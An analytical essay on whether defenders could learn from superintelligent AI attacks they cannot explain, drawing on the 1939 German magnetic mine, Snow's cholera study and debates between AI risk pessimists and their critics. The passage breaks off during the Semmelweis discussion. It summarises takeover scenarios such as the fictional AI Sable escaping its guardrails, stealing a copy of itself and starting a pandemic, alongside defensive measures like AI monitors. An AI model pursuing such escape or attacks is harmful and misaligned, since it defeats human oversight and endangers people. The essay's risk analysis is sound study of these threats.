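# Could defenders learn from attacks that no human understands?

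## What defenders learn from an attack, and why a superintelligence might prevent it

Defenders such as military engineers, epidemiologists and computer security staff usually study an attack to find out what made it possible, and the defences they build tend to stop untried variations as well as exact repeats. Some writers on AI risk doubt that this would work against a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. They argue that its methods might be so strange that people could watch an attack succeed, gather all the evidence, and still not find out how it worked. Their critics reply that any attack has to reach its target through something, whether a machine, a body, a network or a person, and that defenders can study and close those routes without matching the attacker's knowledge.

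Nobody has built a superintelligence, so evidence for either view has to come from games, espionage, medicine, computing and the behaviour of today's AI systems. A naval episode from 1939 is a good starting point because the defenders learned about as well as defenders ever do.

### The magnetic mine

Most sea mines of the time floated on a mooring and exploded when a ship struck them. Minesweepers cleared them by towing a wire that cut the mooring. A magnetic mine lies on the seabed and explodes when a passing steel ship disturbs the earth's magnetic field. It has no mooring to cut, and because it explodes beneath the hull, it can break the ship's keel.

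The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, suspected within a week of the outbreak of war that some German mines were exploding without contact, according to ibiblio's *The Sea Approaches and Coastal Waters*. In early October two ships sank in a channel off Swansea that sweepers had cleared many times. According to Stanley (2020), *Minesweeping in the Second World War*, it became clear with those losses that the mines were magnetic.

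Britain already knew how magnetic mines worked. It had laid some off the Belgian coast in 1918, and in July 1939 the navy had tried out a magnetic sweep that worked reasonably well on British mines. But the navy didn't know the German mines' "firing rule", the exact magnetic change that set them off. A trigger can respond to the size or the speed of a change in the vertical or horizontal part of the field, so a sweep that explodes one design may not explode another. Improvised sweeps exploded a mine now and then. Mines of all kinds sank 27 merchant ships in November, and at one point in the middle of that month only one of the three deep-water channels into the Thames was open.

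On the night of 22 November, sentries at Shoeburyness, on the Thames estuary, saw a German aircraft drop something into the shallows. *Fighting the Secret Weapons*, a wartime narrative, gives the fullest account of the recovery. Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry, a mine specialist from the naval establishment HMS Vernon, walked out to the object at low tide with Chief Petty Officer Baldwin. They had emptied their pockets of metal and carried non-magnetic tools, but they could not know whether the mine was booby-trapped. They took out one detonator, turned the mine over with the help of two colleagues, and found another. By four in the afternoon the mine was safe to move.

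Within twelve hours of the mine's arrival at Portsmouth, the physicist Albert Wood had taken the trigger apart and found out how it worked, as Ouvry recalled in the Journal of the Royal Naval Scientific Service's *Albert Beaumont Wood, O.B.E., D.Sc. Memorial Number* (1965). The mine responded only to a change in the vertical part of the magnetic field, and only in the direction produced by a ship built in the northern hemisphere, whose north magnetic pole points downwards. According to a newspaper description in the archive Papers Past, springs held a pivoted magnet level, and a ship passing close enough pulled it up until it closed an electrical contact. Wood also measured how strong the change had to be and how the trigger behaved over time, and identified which of its features hindered sweeping. Charles Goodeve, who worked on counter-measures at Vernon, remembered the relief of learning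 that the German secret weapon was a refinement of the mine Britain had laid 21 years earlier, which meant his colleagues could drop their most elaborate schemes.

Two defences followed, one of which was a better sweep. The magnetic field around a straight cable carrying a current runs in circles, so directly below the cable it points sideways and has no vertical part. Wood saw that a mine there would not explode, so a floating cable would survive, because it would set off only mines at a distance. This led to the double-L sweep, in which two vessels towed long cables and sent pulses of current through them.

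The other defence was degaussing, which weakened the ship's magnetic field. Crews fitted a cable around the hull, level with the upper deck, and ran a current through it. The level loop produced a vertical field, which opposed the ship's own when the current flowed in the right direction. The mine's needle was then exposed to a much weaker field, wherever the mine lay and whichever aircraft or submarine had laid it. At one time the programme used 1,200 miles of cable a week.

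Sources disagree about how well degaussing worked. *Fighting the Secret Weapons* credits it with almost complete immunity, and The Engineer's *November 1945* with a high degree of it. The ibiblio chapter says that degaussing could not make ships immune and did nothing to reduce the need for sweeping. This account is more believable, because the cancellation is never perfect and a sensitive enough trigger in shallow enough water will detect the remaining field. Understanding the mine also did not make ships safe at once. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, told the Empire in a speech reported in Time's *World War Black Moons* that Britain already knew the mine's secret and would soon master it. In January 1940 alone, by Stanley's count, Britain lost another 90,000 tonnes of shipping.

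### Device, channel and reason

Ouvry and Wood learned several different things from one mine, and they were not equally useful.

They learned where the device's detonators sat, what size of spanner fitted, and how the parachute came off. That helped the next officer who had to open a mine of the same model, but it would have helped very little if German engineers had moved the fittings.

Knowledge of the channel, the ship's magnetic field, was much more useful, and the British had most of this knowledge before anyone went out onto the mud to examine the mine. They knew a defence had to act on the ship's field, because a ship with no magnetic field of its own would be safe from every magnetic mine. Pre-war research into the magnetism of ships had already laid the groundwork for degaussing.

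The engineers also learned why the mine worked. It had a needle that responded, at a known threshold, to the vertical magnetic field of a hull with its north pole downwards. Without knowing this, they could not have worked out which part of the field to cancel or what kind of pulse would set off a mine at a safe distance. They could now work on one trigger instead of trying to guard against every trigger a German designer might have chosen.

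The rest of the discussion uses four terms. A *method* is one way of carrying out an attack, such as a mine with a needle set to the vertical field. A *channel* is a physical, biological, computing or human route through which an attack must act to have its effect. An *attack class* is a set of attacks that share a weakness or a route, so that one defence can stop them all. *Class-level learning* means using one or a few attacks to build a defence against the whole class, including attacks not yet seen. Degaussing is a good example, because a single mine from a mudflat helped to protect ships from mines that German factories had not yet built.

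A defence may cover only part of the channel an attack uses, though, and other attacks through the same channel can still succeed. Frank Smith, a former head of Admiralty research, described in the Journal of the Royal Naval Scientific Service a magnetic mine he had designed in the First World War. It responded to the direction of the horizontal field. He wrote that the measures that protected ships from the German magnetic mine would not have stopped his.

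Learning to counter a whole class of mines did not end the contest for the British, but it forced German designers to keep inventing mines that the countermeasures did not cover. According to Stanley, the Germans introduced mines in May 1940 that responded to either magnetic polarity, so the British had to sweep twice. By August, some mines had arming delays and ship counters, so that they exploded only after several vessels had passed. In October came mines triggered by a ship's sound instead of its magnetic field, and the British had to recover a specimen and start again.

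### The argument and the reply

Attackers know that using a new weapon risks giving the enemy a specimen, and they plan around it. Goodeve recalled that the Admiralty had decided before the war not to lay its own nearly unsweepable mine until it had a counter-measure, except in dire necessity, because it feared the enemy would recover a mine.

A superintelligence might not run that risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, are the best-known pessimists and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book, reports their view that a superintelligence could use science humans don't yet understand to find strategies no human can now anticipate. They compare the resulting war to one between a cavalry regiment of 1825 and a modern army.

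That comparison establishes less than it seems to. Cavalrymen who survived a machine gun would have understood a good deal about it by the evening, and more if they had captured one. An attack that nobody anticipated can still be an excellent teacher. The pessimists need the stronger claim that the attack would stay opaque afterwards, which Yudkowsky has illustrated with an air conditioner in the hands of people who lack the physics to see why it cools. Spelled out, the argument runs:

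1. A surprise attack loses value once used, because defenders learn to stop the class it belongs to.
2. To learn the class, defenders must characterise the attack, that is, work out how it produced its effect.
3. A superintelligence's attacks may resist characterisation, even with all the evidence in hand.
4. So a superintelligence's surprises may keep their value, and it could go on using attacks of the same class.

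The reply starts from the target. In the book's central story an AI called Sable gets past its safety guardrails, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that each obstacle in the story is also a place to make Sable's task harder. AI companies could guard their models better, laboratories could tighten their own security, and cheap AI monitors could read a system's messages for signs of malice. None of this requires anyone to follow Sable's reasoning. In the same form as the argument, the reply runs:

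1. Every attack must act through some physical, biological, computing or human channel.
2. Defenders know the channels, or can find them by studying what the attack did.
3. A defence that closes a channel stops the methods that depend on it, including methods nobody can explain.
4. So defenders can learn to stop a class of attacks without understanding any attack in it, and the surprise loses its value after all.

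Most of these steps are undisputed. The disagreement is over whether learning requires an explanation and whether defenders know the channels, the second step in each list.

The argument's first step assumes that somebody survives to learn from the attack. Britain was lucky that Germany had made only about 1,500 magnetic mines by the outbreak of war and laid 470 of them in the first three months. If the first attack is decisive, it doesn't matter whether the victims could have explained it. But Sable's campaign takes many steps and leaves traces at most of them. In the story, intelligence agencies notice the cyberattacks and blame human hackers, and nobody suspects an AI of starting a plague that lasts for years. Kraus finds this hard to believe. The mistake is also about who was responsible, which people can get wrong even when they understand the attack.

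### The two disputed premises

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the ambiguity of the word "characterise". The argument works only if a single meaning makes both the second and third steps true. If characterising an attack means finding its channel, the second step is plausible, but the third requires the attack to do its damage without the victims ever discovering what it had acted on, which is a bold claim. If it means explaining in full why the attack worked, the third step is easy to believe, but the second looks doubtful.

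The mine gives some support to each side. As the pessimists would expect, the navy knew the channel for weeks but still could not sweep reliably, and losses mounted until Wood had the firing rule. But on 21 November, two days before Ouvry opened the mine, the Admiralty put out the coastal lights in the Thames estuary, which the minelayers had been navigating by, and stopped night traffic in part of the approaches. This brought immediate relief. When the acoustic mine appeared in 1940, the British noticed that the faster ships were exploding and told vessels in shallow water to keep below nine knots, before they had a specimen to study. Such measures are cruder than an explained defence and have worse side effects, since a ship at nine knots is an easier target for aircraft and submarines. But they required less understanding than defenders need according to the second step of the argument,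 and medicine and engineering have many similar measures.

The mine can teach much less about unknown channels. The defenders had built magnetic mines themselves, and Britain had granted a patent on one in 1918. Even the attacker's choices had ordinary causes. *German Induction Mine Units* (1945), a postwar report by the U.S. Naval Technical Mission in Europe, reports that German engineers chose needle triggers because they expected never to have enough nickel for the induction type, in which a changing magnetic field generates a current in a coil. Such shortages narrow the range of methods a defender has to worry about, though an attacker with better science might find a way around them.

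The harder case is a *hidden channel*, a route of attack that defenders have not recognised. A navy that knew nothing of magnetism would have faced one in 1939, when Germany laid magnetic mines. Its ships would have blown up in apparently clear water without touching anything. It might still have noticed that wooden boats crossed the same water unharmed, and begun to build in wood. It is much less certain that defenders facing a superintelligence could count on such a plain clue, because a clever enough attacker would also choose which clues to leave.

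## How far beyond understanding an attack would have to be

An attack that nobody thought of in time is incomprehensible in a weak sense. An attack that nobody can make sense of years later is incomprehensible in a much stronger sense, and it is easy to argue for the weak sense and then draw conclusions that need the strong one. Four words keep the possibilities apart:

- An attack is *unforeseen* if the defenders did not think of it beforehand.
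- It is *unrecognised* if they would not have seen that it would work even with the whole plan in front of them beforehand.
- It is *unexplained* if they have watched it succeed and studied the evidence, and still cannot account for it.
- It is *unexplainable* if they could not grasp it even with a teacher who was trying to help.

These can differ widely. Most people who watch a good card trick can't explain it, though the magician could teach it to them in ten minutes. The magnetic mine of 1939 was hardly even unforeseen, since Britain had laid similar mines itself.

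### What Yudkowsky's texts claim

Yudkowsky's case starts from prediction. An agent is *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't survey all the things it might do. *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, uses the chess program Deep Blue as its classic example. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. A program that is worse than people overall may still surprise them by searching among options they find hard to think about.

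An agent has more room for surprises in some domains than in others. A domain is *rich*, relative to human intelligence, if people can't search it for all the best strategies and don't know enough about how it works to rule much out. Tic-tac-toe on paper isn't rich, and even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. But Arbital imagines a tic-tac-toe program that turns some of its transistors into a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face. That program is acting in the real world, which is about as rich as a domain can be.

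In *strong cognitive uncontainability*, the agent also knows facts that people don't, and uses them to build a strategy that people would not recognise as a winning one even if they saw it in advance. Arbital gives the example of an eleventh-century homeowner who could follow a proposal to run cool river water over nearby surfaces, but to whom a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing. Arbital specifies that he sees the sketch "without running the air conditioner or explaining how it worked". The example therefore shows that people can fail to recognise a plan in advance, but leaves open whether he would understand the air conditioner after using it for an afternoon or having a lesson in physics.

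Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI at least as broadly capable as a human, will kill everyone. In items 28 to 30, he argues that people can't determine whether an AI's plan is safe by reading it. The AI considers options that people don't, so they can't foresee them all (item 28). Its outputs take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so inspecting an output won't show whether its consequences will be good (item 29). A plan for something people can't already do has to rely on something the AI has discovered and they haven't, and if they could work out all the plan's effects before it ran, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field (item 30).

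Item 28 describes unforeseen actions, and items 29 and 30 describe unrecognised ones. All three are about inspecting actions in advance. An investigator who arrives after an attack has a great advantage over these inspectors because he knows what happened.

Item 36 goes further. Yudkowsky writes that people of the thirteenth century would not understand why cold air comes out of an air conditioner even if they were correctly shown the design in advance, because it exploits physical laws they don't know about. He considers the human mind very poorly understood too, and mentions optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and the afterimages that follow a strong stimulus. He argues that anyone who fights a superintelligence in that domain should expect to lose to "magic", meaning that they could see the whole strategy and still not understand why it worked. The word "worked" implies that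 the attack has already happened, so this can be read as a claim that the attack would be unexplained. But the air conditioner example shows only that a design can be unrecognised in advance.

Yudkowsky's most detailed scenario in the same list is easy to follow. An AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades somebody to mix the products, which form a tiny factory, and the factory builds self-copying machines that spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone at the same moment. People dispute whether this could be done, but understanding the proposal requires no new physics. Defenders couldn't learn from such an attack because they would all be dead. Yudkowsky also says that nothing on his list is impossible in principle, and that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence within six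 months. That remark is about building AI, not explaining attacks, but it suggests he doesn't think the decisive ideas are beyond human understanding.

Chapter 6 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes the claim for a general audience. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes its forecast that a superintelligence would come with "weird technology that we didn't even think was possible". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the Aztecs facing guns, and they also imagine somebody teaching an ancient blacksmith to build a refrigerator. Technology that nobody thought possible is unforeseen, and probably unrecognised too. But neither comparison, nor the earlier one of a cavalry regiment facing a modern army, describes an unexplained attack, because survivors would soon learn a good deal about the weapon. Guns may also have mattered less than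 the Aztec comparison suggests. Cortés had so few men that a sustained assault could well have destroyed his force before it reached Aztec territory, and they owed a good deal to diplomacy and luck.

The book's conclusion doesn't depend on strange weapons. *Book Review*, a LessWrong post about the book, agrees that AIs would invent technologies nobody is considering, but adds that a superintelligence would get what it wants even without them. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* makes a similar case for AIs with only human-level ability, which could come to rival human civilisation in numbers and resources. Somebody can therefore reject everything in this section and still expect people to lose. Whether people could understand the methods matters for the narrower claim that survivors of an attack could not learn from it.

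### A running air conditioner in the thirteenth century

An air conditioner moves a fluid around a closed loop of pipe. An electric compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hot, and an outdoor coil passes this heat to the air until the vapour condenses. The liquid then goes through a narrow opening into an indoor coil, where the pressure is low and it evaporates, taking heat out of the room.

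Yudkowsky is surely right that nobody in the thirteenth century could have got this from a drawing. But suppose a patient investigator of the time had the machine itself, running in a wall. He would soon notice that it blows cold air into the room and hot air out of the back. If he cut the cable, the machine would stop, and if he stuffed cloth into the outer grille, the room would stop getting cooler. If he moved the machine to the middle of a closed room and ran it there, the room would slowly get warmer. He could conclude that the machine carries heat from one place to another, and produces some more on the way, rather than making cold.

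He would learn more by opening the case. The pipe is hot just after the part that hums and cold just after a narrow passage. If he pierced the pipe, something would hiss out and the machine would never cool again, though the motor would still run. He could conclude that the cooling depends on a substance held under pressure in the pipe. He already knows that wet skin feels cold in the wind and that water stays cool in a porous jar. He might well guess that something is drying inside the cold pipe, which is about half of the correct explanation.

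He would probably never work out the other half. He could not explain what the cable carries or why squeezing a vapour heats it. He could not make the fluid or the motor, or predict from a drawing whether a different machine would cool a room. By the standard of item 36, he would still not understand why the air comes out cold.

He is in a much better position, though, if he wants to stop such machines. He can cut the cable or block the outer grille. Cutting the cable fails against a machine with a battery or a refrigerator that runs on a gas flame. Blocking the grille works against far more machines, including many he has never seen, because every machine that cools a room by pumping heat out of it has to release that heat somewhere. This follows from thermodynamics, which nobody worked out until the nineteenth century, so he would have no way of knowing that blocking the grille was the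 better defence.

That last point is the example's strongest support for the pessimists. A defender can find a defense that works without knowing why, but with an explanation he would also know how far he can rely on it. An investigator with a single specimen and no theory can't tell which of its features every such machine must have and which are accidents of this one.

His task is also easier than a real defender's might be. His machine sits still and repeats its effect whenever he likes, and nobody is trying to mislead him. An attacker could use a device that ran once and destroyed itself. If the machine were hidden in another building and the only evidence were a cold room, he would have to find the duct before he could begin. The British were in a similar position with the magnetic mine until they recovered one.

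### How much is still unknown

An attack can go unrecognised only if people don't know something important. One argument that such gaps in knowledge exist comes from human psychology, which is complicated and has many pathways that nobody has mapped. The ways people have found to exploit it so far often came as a surprise, and more such surprises seem likely.

Another argument is historical. People in the tenth century had the same brains as people in the twentieth, yet they could not have recognised most of the best twentieth-century solutions to their own problems. Earlier generations wrongly believed they had found the true laws of the universe, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present generation were the first to be right.

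This is good evidence that strange technology is on the way, but weaker evidence about where it will come from. Engineers still use Newton's mechanics to design bridges, even though it turned out to be false, because the theories that replaced it give almost the same answers for objects of that size and speed. New physics has mostly been found where nobody could measure before. The historical argument is therefore much stronger for brains, which are still hard to measure, than for bridges.

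The arguments on the other side rely on domains that people know well. Chemists have measured the rules of chemistry very precisely and know how those rules arise from the behaviour of molecules, so they can be confident that no agent, however clever, will turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. A weaker argument relies on the apparent absence of aliens. If it were possible to travel faster than light to places nobody had visited before, that absence would be even harder to explain, so it is slight evidence against that kind of surprise.

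Physicists can make gold out of other elements with a particle accelerator. This doesn't break the chemist's rule, because an accelerator isn't a chemical reagent. But an alchemist who concluded from the rule that nobody could ever flood the market with artificial gold would be relying on the high cost of accelerators without knowing that they exist. Well-established knowledge puts firm limits on the routes it covers, but it doesn't help anyone notice a route that was left off the list, such as a hidden channel.

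*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* grants that no amount of intelligence can override fundamental physics. A commenter replies that the laws in textbooks are human models, and that even thermodynamics might be an artefact of those models. Nobody can rule this out, but an attack that relied on a gap in thermodynamics would have to use one that engineers have missed in two centuries of building engines and refrigerators, and defenders have more pressing threats to worry about.

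Yudkowsky and Soares mostly argue from science that already exists. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the book's website, they concede that a scientist of 1850 would have struggled to guess most of the inventions of the next hundred years, but say he could have guessed some, since people have foreseen some technologies long before anyone could build them. They expect tiny self-copying factories because algae already are such factories, which run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. They also cite a 1959 lecture in which the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the world's books would fit into a speck of matter one two-hundredth of an inch wide. He allowed a hundred atoms for each bit, which he knew was enough because DNA uses about fifty.

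Defenders can make calculations of this kind too. A biologist who accepts that somebody could build an improved alga can ask what it would have to take in, how fast it could spread and what might poison it. Those questions would give her somewhere to start, even if the alga's exact design were well beyond her. Nobody can make such calculations about the human mind, so Yudkowsky's choice of it in item 36 is sensible for his side of the argument.

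### Teachable ideas and brute facts

If a superintelligence finds something nobody knew, the discovery might be an idea that a person could learn, or a fact with no explanation short enough for anyone to hold in mind.

Many feats that look like magic can be learned. *Intelligence Is Not Magic* collects several by humans to show how easily people are amazed. A player of a geography game names Indonesia from a photograph of blue sky, and the drug lord El Chapo runs his empire from a prison cell. Commenters on the essay explain much of this by pointing out that the player has practised a great deal and his famous video is a selection of his best moments, and that El Chapo had a brother outside and suitcases of cash for the guards. These are human tricks in familiar settings, so they can't show what a superintelligence might do, but they do show that people's astonishment at a feat is a poor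 guide to whether it has an explanation.

Strong chess players can follow most of what a superhuman program does, even when they would never have thought of it. In Go, AlphaGo's move 37 may have been a new style that people could adopt after rethinking some of their ideas. But chess also has endgame tables, which programs compile by checking every possible continuation from positions with few pieces. Some of the forced wins take fifty moves. A player can replay such a win and confirm that it works, but there may be no explanation of why it works that is shorter than the table itself, and certainly none as simple as "the knight attacks two pieces at once". If a superintelligence's inventions are like that, it would have no simpler explanation to give people, even if it were willing to teach them.

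The obvious reply is that an endgame table comes from exhaustive search, not intelligence. The program checked every position, which is possible only because there are few enough of them. Nobody can check every possible virus or every arrangement of atoms in a tiny machine, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their size. An inventor in those fields needs some way to ignore nearly all the candidates, and a person might be able to learn a rule for which ones to ignore.

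This reply is persuasive about brute force, but it assumes that a good rule must also be short, and today's AI systems give us reason to doubt that. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, also on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares contrast Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote every part and can say what each one does, with language models such as ChatGPT. They say it is unclear whether such a model could have a description that is both complete and short, since the machinery behind one piece of behaviour may be scattered over a thousand places. A future AI's sense of which molecules are worth trying could be just as scattered, so that it would work even though nobody could write it down.

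But defenders can understand an attack without understanding how the attacker came up with it. Nobody can fully explain why a language model chose certain words for a fraudulent email, but the email still needs somebody to click on the link. An unexplained molecule would still have to enter the body and bind to something there. The scattered rule accounts for how the attacker found the method, which defenders usually don't need to know.

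An attack that works for no general reason would also be hard to reuse. A fifty-move chess win starts from one exact position, and moving a single pawn one square might make the whole sequence useless. A complete table would also cover the new position, but no such table can exist outside small games. An attacker who had found one long, inexplicable sequence that worked against one system would therefore have to search again whenever the defenders changed something. The attacks most likely to work against many targets exploit a regularity, which gives investigators something to find. This is a reason to expect most attacks to leave a pattern, but some might not, because a fast enough search could find new sequences faster than defenders make changes.

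People can often tell that there is something to explain even when they have no explanation. Software that recognises images relies partly on patterns humans can't see. Researchers know these patterns are real because the software gets worse when they erase them. The thirteenth-century investigator needed only the same test, removing something and seeing whether the effect goes away, to discover that the cable mattered.

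### Explanations that come too late

Some arguments are about what people can *ever* understand or predict about a mind greater than theirs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has offered a short proof that a superintelligence must be unpredictable. If people could always predict its decisions, they could make the same decisions themselves and would be as intelligent as it is, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. This is a general form of the Deep Blue argument and has the same limits. It rules out perfect prediction of every decision, but a weak player can still predict that Deep Blue will win. The argument also doesn't apply to explanation after the event. Most mathematicians could not have found the hardest proofs in their field, but they can follow them once somebody else has found them. Yudkowsky and Soares make the related point that people understand what fire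 is, even though nobody may ever be able to say which fragment of a log will become the first ember to float away.

The philosopher Colin McGinn's notion of *cognitive closure* has more to do with explanation. A mind is closed to a subject if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that subject. McGinn suspects that human minds are closed to how the brain produces consciousness. Wait But Why illustrates this kind of limit with a chimpanzee, which can get used to the sight of a skyscraper but will never understand that humans built it, or that anyone could build such a thing. If superintelligences are to humans as humans are to chimpanzees, some of their methods would be impossible to explain to us.

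The physicist David Deutsch denies that a superintelligence's work could be beyond humans in the way a skyscraper is beyond a chimpanzee. He holds that humans are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood, using paper and computers when they run short of memory or speed. On this view, a chimpanzee fails to understand the skyscraper because it can't create explanations. Deutsch thinks that humans already have this ability and that a superintelligence would have no further kind of understanding that humans lack.

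Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Deutsch here than their air conditioner example might suggest. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* they write that claims of ineffability have an extremely poor track record in science, and recall that people were once confident chemistry and physics could never explain life. They are discussing intelligence, not the weapons it might create, but the pattern they describe is general: people keep assuming that what is mysterious today must always be mysterious.

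Neither McGinn's argument nor Deutsch's settles whether defenders would learn in time. Deutsch may be right that people could eventually understand any attack, but in the same passage Yudkowsky and Soares note that people sometimes solve a mystery quickly and sometimes take hundreds of years. A navy can't use an explanation that will take two hundred years to find. Someone from the sixteenth century could probably learn from a teacher how a nuclear bomb works, but this wouldn't change the outcome of a war between sixteenth-century England and the present-day United States, because the teacher would be on the American side.

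The pessimists therefore don't need attacks that are unexplainable. They need attacks that stay unexplained for as long as the conflict lasts. If *E* is the time defenders take to find out enough about an attack, *B* the time they take to build and install a defence, and *N* the time until the attacker strikes again by the same route, learning prevents the next blow only when

*E* + *B* < *N*.

A longer *E* hurts the defenders, whether it comes from a limit of the human mind, a missing specimen or evidence the attacker has tampered with. A shorter *N* hurts them just as much. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite their estimate that superintelligences could think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing hardware. At that rate, a superintelligence could do about 27 years of human thinking in a day. An attack that a human laboratory could explain in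 a month might then be as little use to the defenders as one it could never explain.

An AI that thinks faster still has to wait for cells to grow and for deliveries to reach a factory. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would have to spend some time on physical tests, though they doubt that this would slow a superintelligence much. The sixteenth-century comparison has a similar weakness, because it begins after one side has gained five centuries of progress. To reach that position, an AI would have to finish all the necessary research and building before anyone noticed and interfered. How likely that is depends much more on laboratories, supply chains and surveillance than on the limits of human understanding.

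*E* is the time it takes to learn enough for a defence, which may be much shorter than the time it takes to reach a full explanation. For thousands of years before anybody knew what burning was, people put out fires with water and cleared strips of ground to stop them spreading.

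## How defences can cover a class of attacks whose workings are unknown

A strip of cleared ground stops a fire, whether lightning or an arsonist started it, because fire needs fuel to spread. The reply to the pessimists is based on cases like this. An attack is a chain of causes from the attacker to the harm, and a defender only has to break one link. Many different attacks share the last links, which are in the defenders' own bodies, buildings and machines.

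### Defending downstream

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent emails to get into a company's systems. A criminal might use AI to scan social media, pick out promising employees and write each of them a convincing message. None of these steps is harmful by itself, and a model asked for a persuasive email can't tell whether the email is for marketing or phishing. They conclude that the main defences have to operate where the email arrives rather than in the model. Spam filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training took decades to develop against human criminals, and they don't depend on who or what wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same claim about misaligned AI, meaning AI that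 acts against the intentions of its developers or users.

They call the general policy *resilience*, which includes both closing channels and limiting the damage when an attack gets through. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, 2026) applies it to biology. A biological attacker needs materials, access to specialised equipment and practical laboratory skills. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials now, which would help whether or not the attacker's plan came from an AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

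Other writers reach a similar conclusion from physics. A superintelligence would have to obtain energy and move it to where it was needed, and its engines would face the same efficiency limits as ours, so even its best inventions might look like improved versions of things people have already considered. This is reasonable, but it helps defenders less than it seems to, because to stop an attack they need to know which of the physically possible routes it takes. Conservation of energy rules out a machine that needs no power, for example, but it permits every disease that has ever existed.

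Advanced AI could also strengthen the defenders. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this case in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years and, in one ending, kills everyone with a biological weapon. Buterin points out that in the same scenario people are curing cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that defenders in such a world would have far better tools than today's, and that the attack would be much less certain to succeed.

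In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, responds to Narayanan and Kapoor. The group agrees that such defences are valuable early on, while AI is close to human level, because they give people time to find something better. Beyond that level, it expects the comparison with phishing to fail. It borrows a joke from James Mickens, who divides computer security into two cases, depending on whether your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. In the joke, a good password will probably protect you from anyone else, but Mossad will ignore your encryption and replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium.

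Ordinary computer security depends on three assumptions: you know that some parts of your system can be trusted, no attacker will spend a government's resources on you in particular, and the legal system will survive the attack. A hostile superintelligence might break all three. Intelligence agencies already can't rely on the first, so they worry that their own employees may be spies.

The victim in the AI Futures Project's uranium phone example could understand the attack. Radiation is a familiar physical channel, and a cheap detector would find it. Encryption fails because it guards a different channel. The example therefore illustrates a problem of coverage. A powerful attacker will look for whichever channel the defenders have left open, and it may not need an incomprehensible method to use it. The group's own solution is to avoid having such an enemy.

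Narayanan and Kapoor have declined to answer the group point by point because they think the two sides disagree about which questions are central. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, and they leave military AI out of their analysis. They concede in the Knight Institute essay that some resilience measures, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to control. Their proposals are therefore better suited to defending against criminals with AI tools than against the attacker the pessimists have in mind. Whether the channel reply works against that attacker depends on how defenders find a channel and how many attacks they suffer before they close it.

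### Finding the channel without a theory

A defender who doesn't know how an attack works can still compare the people it harmed with those it didn't. If all the victims had something the others lacked, the defender can remove it and see whether the harm stops. Doctors had to use this method for a long time before they knew what caused infectious disease.

When cholera returned to London in 1854, John Snow suspected the water, though most doctors blamed foul air. He thought the sick passed something in their waste that multiplied inside the next victim, but he couldn't isolate or identify it. Robert Koch did both about thirty years later.

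Snow found his comparison in south London, where two companies had laid water pipes down the same streets. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company took its water from a stretch of the Thames full of London's sewage. The Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream in 1852, above the worst of the sewage. Neighbours who breathed the same air and earned similar wages therefore drank different water, often without knowing whose it was. Snow went to the houses where people had died and asked which company supplied the water. If nobody knew, he tested the water for salt, because one company's water contained far more than the other's.

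In the first seven weeks of the cholera epidemic, Snow counted 1,263 deaths in 40,046 houses that got their water from Southwark and Vauxhall, and 98 deaths in 26,107 houses that got it from Lambeth. That is 315 deaths per 10,000 houses, compared with 37. Foul air could not explain this difference between people living next door to each other. A household that learned of Snow's figures could protect itself by changing its water, even if it knew nothing about bacteria. The change would also have protected it against typhoid, which spreads through water too.

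Snow is more famous for the Broad Street pump in Soho, but the pump is weaker evidence, because people can learn from an intervention only if the harm would otherwise have continued. He persuaded the parish to remove the pump's handle on 8 September, when the local outbreak was already fading, partly because many residents had fled. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether removing the handle had helped.

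Ignaz Semmelweis had a better chance to intervene at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics. Between 1841 and 1846, about 10% of the mothers in the first clinic died, mostly of childbed fever, compared with about 4% in the second. The clinics admitted women on alternating days, so the difference was unlikely to come from the patients. Semmelweis ruled out crowding because the second clinic was more crowded. He had women in the first clinic give birth on their sides, as they did in the second, and asked a priest to stop ringing a bell as he walked through the ward, in case the sound was frightening patients to death. Neither change helped.

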